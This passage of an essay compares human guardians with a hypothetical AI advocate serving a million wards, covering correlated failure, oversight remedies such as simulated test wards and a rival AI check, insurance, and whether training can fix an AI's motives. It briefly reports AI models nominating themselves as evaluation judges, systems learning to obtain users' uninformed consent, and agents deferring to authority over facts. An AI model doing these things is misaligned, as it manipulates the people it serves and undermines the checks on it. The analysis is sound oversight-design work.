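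### When one model serves a million people

Suppose a million people each have their own guardian, and each guardian has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others. About 20,000 people will have a guardian who fails, and the number will almost always be between 19,500 and 20,500. Suppose instead that one AI model serves all million people and has a 2% chance of failing. The expected number of people harmed is still 20,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. If the model had the same risk every year, the chance of at least one such failure within 35 years would be about 51%.

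Human failures aren't fully independent either, because one guardian or judge can handle many cases. Rebecca Fierle, a guardian, had about 450 wards, and Mark Ciavarella, a judge, decided thousands of children's cases. But after they lost their positions, other guardians and judges could take over. If an AI advocate serving a million people had to be withdrawn, no court system could find a million human guardians in a week to replace it.

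A shared model makes some faults easier to notice and repair. If it stopped reporting unpaid bills, somebody would probably notice within days, and one correction would fix it for everyone. But a slight bias toward nursing homes could go unnoticed for years, because there would be no other advocates to compare it with.

Using several suppliers would make the worst case less likely. With five models that each serve 200,000 people and fail independently, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 10%, but the chance that all five fail is about three in a billion. In practice, the models would learn from much of the same text, so their faults would overlap and a joint failure would be much more likely than that.

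### Human remedies and their AI counterparts

| Human remedy | Evidence from human advocates | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Seven of the ten guardians GAO described in most detail already held a licence or certificate | Tests of each version, together with its operator's instructions, before use and after every change |
| Audits | They uncover missing reports and dead wards, but guardians write most of what auditors read | Checks of independent logs against bank and care records, and access to training data |
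| Visitors | They can see what reports leave out, but nobody has measured how much abuse they find | Visits by people, and simulated wards that the AI can't tell from real ones |
| Separate counsel | Full guardianship was half as common in a Pennsylvania pilot with specially trained lawyers, but results for children's advocates are mixed | A second AI from another supplier, with separate funding |
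| Bonds | They can repay stolen money but do nothing about neglect or isolation | Insurance that the operator pays for |
| Exit rights | Wards rarely regain their rights, and Britney Spears needed 13 years | A fixed end date, after which an independent body must renew or replace the AI |

Licensing could work better for AI advocates than it has for guardians, because testers can examine the system that will do the work. But a license would be of little use if the operator could change the system's instructions afterward, since instructions alone influenced most of the models in the flight experiment.

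The court, not the first AI, should choose the second AI. In *The Quiet Bundling*, AI models that designed an evaluation system tended to nominate themselves as its judge. Separate funding matters too, as it does for human lawyers like the one whose family trust had lent Friend money.

Insurance is harder to arrange when many wards share one AI model. If each failure costs a ward $10,000, an insurer of a million independent guardians can expect to pay about $200 million every year and can cover that by charging each ward $200. With one shared model, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails. Few insurers could promise to pay that much, so the government might have to guarantee whatever they couldn't cover.

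Replacing an AI should be easier than replacing one of the few guardians who will take difficult cases. A new AI could take over a million cases at once and read all of its predecessor's logs. This advantage disappears if only one company can supply the system or if the previous operator owns the logs, so a court should settle both points before it appoints anyone.

### Whether trained motives make the comparison misleading

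One objection to this is that developers can shape an AI's motives by choosing what to reward in training, whereas a court can only choose among guardians who already want money, comfort and respect. Developers might produce an advocate with no interests that compete with the ward's. Nobody could bribe that advocate or wear it down with overwork. The deterrence model wouldn't apply either, because the AI would gain nothing from abuse and wouldn't fear prison.

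This is partly right, since penalties would have to fall on the company, and developers can retrain a model, which isn't possible with a human guardian such as April Parks. Developers may also learn to predict what training will do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

So far, though, training hasn't reliably produced the motives that developers want, as the late versions of o3 show. Benthall and Shekman point out that a system trained to maximise ad clicks can learn to get users' uninformed consent even if nobody designed it to. AI also learns habits from human writing. Researchers have looked for "authority bias" in AI agents, the tendency to favour a speaker's status over the facts. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, the computer scientist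 Anvesh Rao Vijjini explains that the agents copy the dynamics of real conversations. An AI advocate with this habit might defer to any doctor or guardian who sounded confident.

Human advocates have also failed without being greedy, as Texas officials did with foster children and Fierle may have done with her do-not-resuscitate orders. An AI advocate could be sincere and still be wrong, and a ward who couldn't correct Fierle couldn't correct the AI either. The company that supplies the AI will employ people who want money and promotion and who can change what it does.
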